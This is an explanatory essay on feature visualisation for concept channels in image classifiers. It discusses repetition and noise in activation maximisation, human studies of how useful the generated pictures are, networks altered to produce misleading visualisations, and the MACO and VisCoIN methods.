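In a deep network, copies of a concept's pattern can overlap and merge, so a picture for "beak" may show many beak fragments instead of a bird with one beak. Parekh, Bouniot and colleagues (2025) describe this problem on large images in *Restyling Unsupervised Concept Based Interpretable Networks with Generative Models*, where activation maximisation produced repeated patterns related to the concept but hard to interpret. In one example, a viewer would struggle to tell that the concept was a yellow head, even though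 the optimisation had started from a real photograph.

### Keeping the picture natural

Noise, as well as repetition, makes these images hard to read. Without constraints, the optimiser usually finds fine-grained patterns that activate the channel strongly but look nothing like a photograph. Olah and colleagues relate these patterns to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a network. They suspect that pooling and strides larger than 1 contribute, because both create checkerboard patterns in the gradient.

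"Feature Visualization" describes three kinds of constraint. Frequency penalties discourage differences between neighbouring pixels, or blur the picture at each step, which suppresses noise but also weakens real edges. Transformation robustness shifts, rotates or rescales the picture slightly before each step, so that a pattern survives only if it still activates the channel after a small change. The article's settings included shifts of up to 16 pixels and rotations of up to 5 degrees. A learned prior is a separate model of what real pictures look like, and the optimiser searches only among pictures that are likely under that model.

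Learned priors give the most realistic results, but Olah and colleagues warn that it may be unclear what came from the network and what came from the prior. For example, a prior trained on images of birds could add a whole bird around a patch of red because red patches in those images usually appear with birds.

### When the target is a pooled concept score

With global average pooling, maximising the concept score is the same as the channel objective, so it encourages the same repetition. If the model turns the score $s$ into a probability $p$ with a sigmoid, the gradient becomes:

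$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x}=p(1-p)\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial x}$$

The gradient of a concept's sigmoid probability points in the same direction as the gradient of its score $s$, but it shrinks as the probability approaches 1. At $s=4$ it is about a fourteenth of its size at $s=0$ for the same $\partial s/\partial x$, so it is simpler to maximise $s$ directly. Softmax probabilities cause a worse problem, because the optimiser can raise one class's probability by lowering the scores of the others. Using a separate sigmoid for each concept avoids this.

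A concept neuron on averaged features gives every picture the same score as the equivalent channel with a 1 by 1 filter. Activation maximisation will therefore produce the same picture for both, given the same starting noise and settings. This means the picture's readability isn't evidence for or against the channel layout.

Klein and colleagues use 3 by 3 filters and apply no nonlinearity before averaging, so the score depends almost entirely on the sum of each filter's nine weights. Arranging features in the pattern that those weights describe therefore does little to raise the score, and the image generated for a filter that had learned the outline of a beak might not show one.

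Max pooling would change the generated image more. It sends the gradient only to the highest cell, so the optimisation doesn't directly reward further copies of the pattern. With average pooling, targeting a single cell of the concept map has a similar effect. Neither change guarantees a compact pattern, because every cell of the last grid in Inception-v3 can depend on the whole image.

### Possible causes of the failed bird pictures

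Klein and colleagues, who generated their images with the Python package flashtorch, attributed the poor readability to the complexity of birds, but didn't test this or any other explanation. A measurement by Parekh and colleagues makes this explanation less convincing. They applied activation maximisation to FLINT, an earlier model that discovers concepts without labels, and compared the results with real photographs using the Fréchet inception distance (FID). FID measures how far apart two sets of images are in another network's feature space, and lower values mean the sets are more alike. The distance was 21.1 for faces, 26.6 for CUB birds and 45.7 for cars. Distances from different datasets aren't strictly comparable, but birds don't appear to be unusually difficult.

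Weak constraints on the optimisation are the easiest alternative explanation to check. Klein and colleagues don't report their settings, so high-frequency noise may have dominated both of the pictures they show. Running the optimisation again with small shifts, rotations and a frequency penalty would test this. If the new pictures were clear, the channels were not the reason the originals were hard to read.

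The channels may also have learned correlated features. With species-level labels, a beak channel could respond to the heads and wings of the species that have that beak, and its picture would then combine pieces of several birds. Better constraints might make those pieces recognisable but wouldn't remove them. Olah and colleagues argue that optimisation separates what causes a response from what only accompanies it. That helps when a channel detects red legs and a white patch happens to appear beside them. But if the channel has learned to respond to the patch itself, a faithful picture will show the patch.

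A polysemantic channel could produce a confusing mixture even with perfect constraints. Olah and colleagues found one unit in GoogLeNet that responded to cats, foxes and car bodies. They revealed such mixtures by generating several pictures together and adding a term that rewards differences between them. For another unit, a single picture suggested that it detected the tops of dogs' heads, but the varied pictures showed that it responded mostly to fur. The extra term can introduce unrelated details, such as eyes, so Olah and colleagues recommend checking the results against real photographs.

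Colour needs a different explanation because it has no shape of its own. A picture of brown blotches may accurately show what a brown-plumage channel detects, but a viewer who expects a bird will still find it unreadable. This could explain why the upper-body picture is hard to read, but not why the beak picture is.

Klein and colleagues guess that centred photographs made the colour more concentrated in the upper-body picture. This is plausible, since averaged features can encode position. But the objective weights every cell nearly equally, and the random starting noise can affect where a patch forms. Generating the picture from several starting points would show whether the patch stays in the middle.

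### Whether generated pictures help people

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether people could still learn something useful from pictures that look strange. They generated pictures for GoogLeNet channels using the channel-mean objective and the method of Olah and colleagues. Participants saw nine pictures that strongly activated a channel and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more.

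In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time when the examples were generated pictures and 92% when they were real photographs. Without examples, they scored close to the 50% expected by chance. In a second experiment, 23 participants scored 72% with generated pictures and 91% with photographs. Participants were also faster and more confident with photographs. Experts did no better than other people, and channels chosen for their clear pictures had only a small, statistically insignificant advantage over random ones.

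Photographs have an advantage over generated images in this test because the test images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that an explanation is meant to show how a network treats natural images, which seems right for a bird classifier. Their test was also easy, since the two photographs came from opposite extremes of the channel's activation range. The channels that people found easy tended to show clear object parts or shapes, which is mildly encouraging for a "beak" channel but less so for a "brown wing" channel.

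For concept channels, a more relevant question is whether generated images help people tell which part of a photograph matters. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activated a GoogLeNet channel and made two copies, each with a 90 by 90 pixel square covering a different place. One square was placed to lower the channel's mean activation as much as possible, and the other to lower it as little as possible. Participants chose the copy that they thought still activated the channel more.

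Online participants were right 67% of the time with generated pictures and 60% with no examples at all. With other kinds of example, including photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important patch, they were right 66% to 67% of the time. A simple rule of choosing the version that left the main object more visible scored about 63%. Generated pictures therefore gave people a little information about location, but no more than ordinary photographs did. The two lead researchers also took the test and did only slightly better than the online participants, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the low scores.

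*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Thomas Klein and Brendel, 2023), a larger study, extended the first result to other networks by testing 767 units from nine models. Real photographs were more helpful than generated pictures in every model. A ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples produced more helpful pictures than the ordinary version, but photographs were still much more helpful.

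On a slightly harder task, where the test photographs came from around the 99th percentile of activation instead of the very top, accuracy with generated pictures fell close to chance. Accuracy with photographs also dropped sharply. A picture of what activates a channel most can apparently be a poor guide to its more typical responses.

In the 2023 study, the researchers also tested whether units were easier to understand when their activation had a clear peak in one place. They expected this, but found no reliable relationship. The result does not support the idea that a compact concept map makes a channel's meaning easier to grasp. However, these units came from ordinary training without concept labels, so a channel trained on "red leg" might behave differently.

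### Pictures that mislead about ordinary photographs

Generated pictures can also be entirely unrelated to how a network handles photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, proved this by building networks that behave almost normally but produce false pictures. Suppose unit $F$ detects feathers and unit $D$ detects doughnuts. They added a classifier $E$ that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a generated picture at any stage of optimisation. The new unit's output is in effect:

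$$A=\mathrm{ReLU}(D-kE)+\mathrm{ReLU}\big(F-k(1-E)\big)$$

With a large constant $k$, the first term is zero for photographs and the second is zero for generated pictures. The unit therefore detects feathers in photographs, but activation maximisation produces a picture of a doughnut. Geirhos and colleagues changed the generated pictures for every unit in GoogLeNet's last layer, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

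Their second method needs no classifier. Generated pictures usually activate a channel much more strongly than any photograph does, so they added a component that switches on only above the range that photographs reach. In one ResNet-50 layer, this made the generated pictures for all 512 channels nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy.

Geirhos and colleagues tested unaltered networks, which is more relevant here because nobody suspects that Klein and colleagues manipulated their model. They reasoned that a good generated picture of a cat should activate many of the same units as photographs of cats. They found that networks process generated pictures and photographs along largely different paths, and concluded that the generated pictures don't explain how networks process natural images. They also proved that activation maximisation can't be guaranteed to be reliable without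 prior knowledge of the network.

The conclusion is a little strong, given that generated pictures raised people's accuracy to 82% in the first human study. A picture crowded with beaks might activate an unusual combination of units and still correctly show that one channel detects beaks. But the finding is a good reason to check generated pictures. For a "red leg" channel, one could pass the generated picture back through the network and compare the channels it activates with those that real red-legged birds activate.

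### MACO: fixing the strength of each frequency

Newer methods try to make the pictures clearer. Magnitude constrained optimisation (MACO) does so without a learned image generator. It treats the picture as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its alignment). *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) explains that MACO holds the magnitudes fixed, to keep the result close to natural images, and changes only the phases:

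$$x=\mathcal F^{-1}\big(r\,e^{i\varphi}\big)$$

Here $r$ contains the fixed magnitudes, $\varphi$ contains the phases that the optimiser adjusts, and $\mathcal F^{-1}$ is the inverse Fourier transform, which adds up the waves. The optimiser can't strengthen the finest waves, so high-frequency noise can't dominate the picture. MACO also produces a map of which parts of the generated picture matter most.

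This constraint contains no information about beaks or birds, so MACO is less likely than a learned prior to add a plausible object unrelated to what the channel detects. For the same reason, it can't guarantee a recognisable picture. Random phases with natural magnitudes produce something like clouds, and a mixed channel will still produce a mixed picture. Fixing the magnitudes may also work badly for colour concepts, because the average level of each colour is the wave with zero frequency. An optimiser that can change only phases therefore has little control over how brown the whole picture is.

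A human study in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) found that a vision transformer was harder to interpret than ResNet50 or VGG16, so better constraints on the optimization evidently don't remove the differences in interpretability between networks.

### VisCoIN: drawing concepts with an image generator

Parekh and colleagues replace activation maximisation with a generator trained on real photographs. Their model, VisCoIN, learns 256 concepts on CUB without concept labels. It max-pools each concept's 3 by 3 map into a score, and a linear layer predicts the species from these scores. A concept translator converts the maps into an input for the generator, and training pushes the generator's output towards the original photograph.

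A user can see what a concept means by multiplying its activation for a photograph by up to 4 and comparing the new picture with the original reconstruction. For one concept, this made the bird's red eye larger. A change to a recognisable bird is much easier to interpret than a field of texture. The pictures are also closer to real photographs, with an FID of 11.7 on CUB, compared with 26.6 for activation maximisation on FLINT.

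That comparison is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a generator trained on birds will produce bird-like pictures whatever the concepts contain. VisCoIN's ablation shows this. One of its losses, with weight $\gamma$, encourages reconstructions for which a separate, pretrained classifier makes the same prediction as for the photograph. To measure faithfulness, Parekh and colleagues removed the concepts that mattered most to a prediction, generated a new picture, and recorded how far the predicted class's probability fell. The table gives the median drop and LPIPS, which measures how different the reconstruction looks from the original photograph.

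| Weight $\gamma$ | Faithfulness (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.520 | 13.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.146 | 0.545 | 15.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.236 | 0.607 | 8.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.240 | 0.634 | 11.5 |

The version with almost no faithfulness produced the reconstructions that looked most like the original photographs. A weight of 0.2 produced the most natural pictures as a group, but they resembled their originals less. Neither resemblance nor naturalness reliably indicates whether the pictures contain the evidence the model uses.

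Part of each picture doesn't come from the concepts. The generator takes 14 input vectors, and VisCoIN predicts five of them from a separate "support" representation, which the species prediction doesn't use. These five vectors control the coarsest features and the finest details. When a user changes one concept, the support representation stays fixed, so the difference between the pictures before and after the change comes from that concept. But the translator and generator determine what the difference looks like. If red legs usually occur with white patches, the translator and generator could learn to draw both for the red-legs concept.

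One concept for faces mixed two features, changing both an eye squint and a beard. Parekh and colleagues acknowledge that a concept may contain extra information and that the generated images won't show features the generator can't draw.

They also tested whether each concept had a consistent effect. They trained a separate network to predict the 312 CUB attributes, then compared its predictions for pictures with a concept switched off and turned up. For each concept, they found the attribute whose predicted probability most often rose by more than 0.1. On average, that attribute's probability rose by this much in 64% of relevant pictures, compared with 40% for FLINT. This is useful evidence that the changes aren't arbitrary, but choosing the best of 312 attributes tends to raise the score, and a consistent change could still involve the wrong part of the bird.

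Another check is to pass the generated images back through the model. VisCoIN identified the species in 79.4% of real test photographs but only 58% of its reconstructions, so the generator loses or alters some of the evidence the model uses. FLINT identified the species in 4.5% of its reconstructions, which suggests that a good generator preserves much more of that evidence.

Parekh and colleagues leave models with labelled concepts to future work. A "red leg" channel could be tested directly by turning up the concept, cutting out only the altered legs, and pasting them onto the original reconstruction. If the channel's score rises about as much as it does for the fully altered picture, the legs account for the change. If the score hardly moves, even though the new legs look convincing, the channel was probably responding to other changes in the picture.
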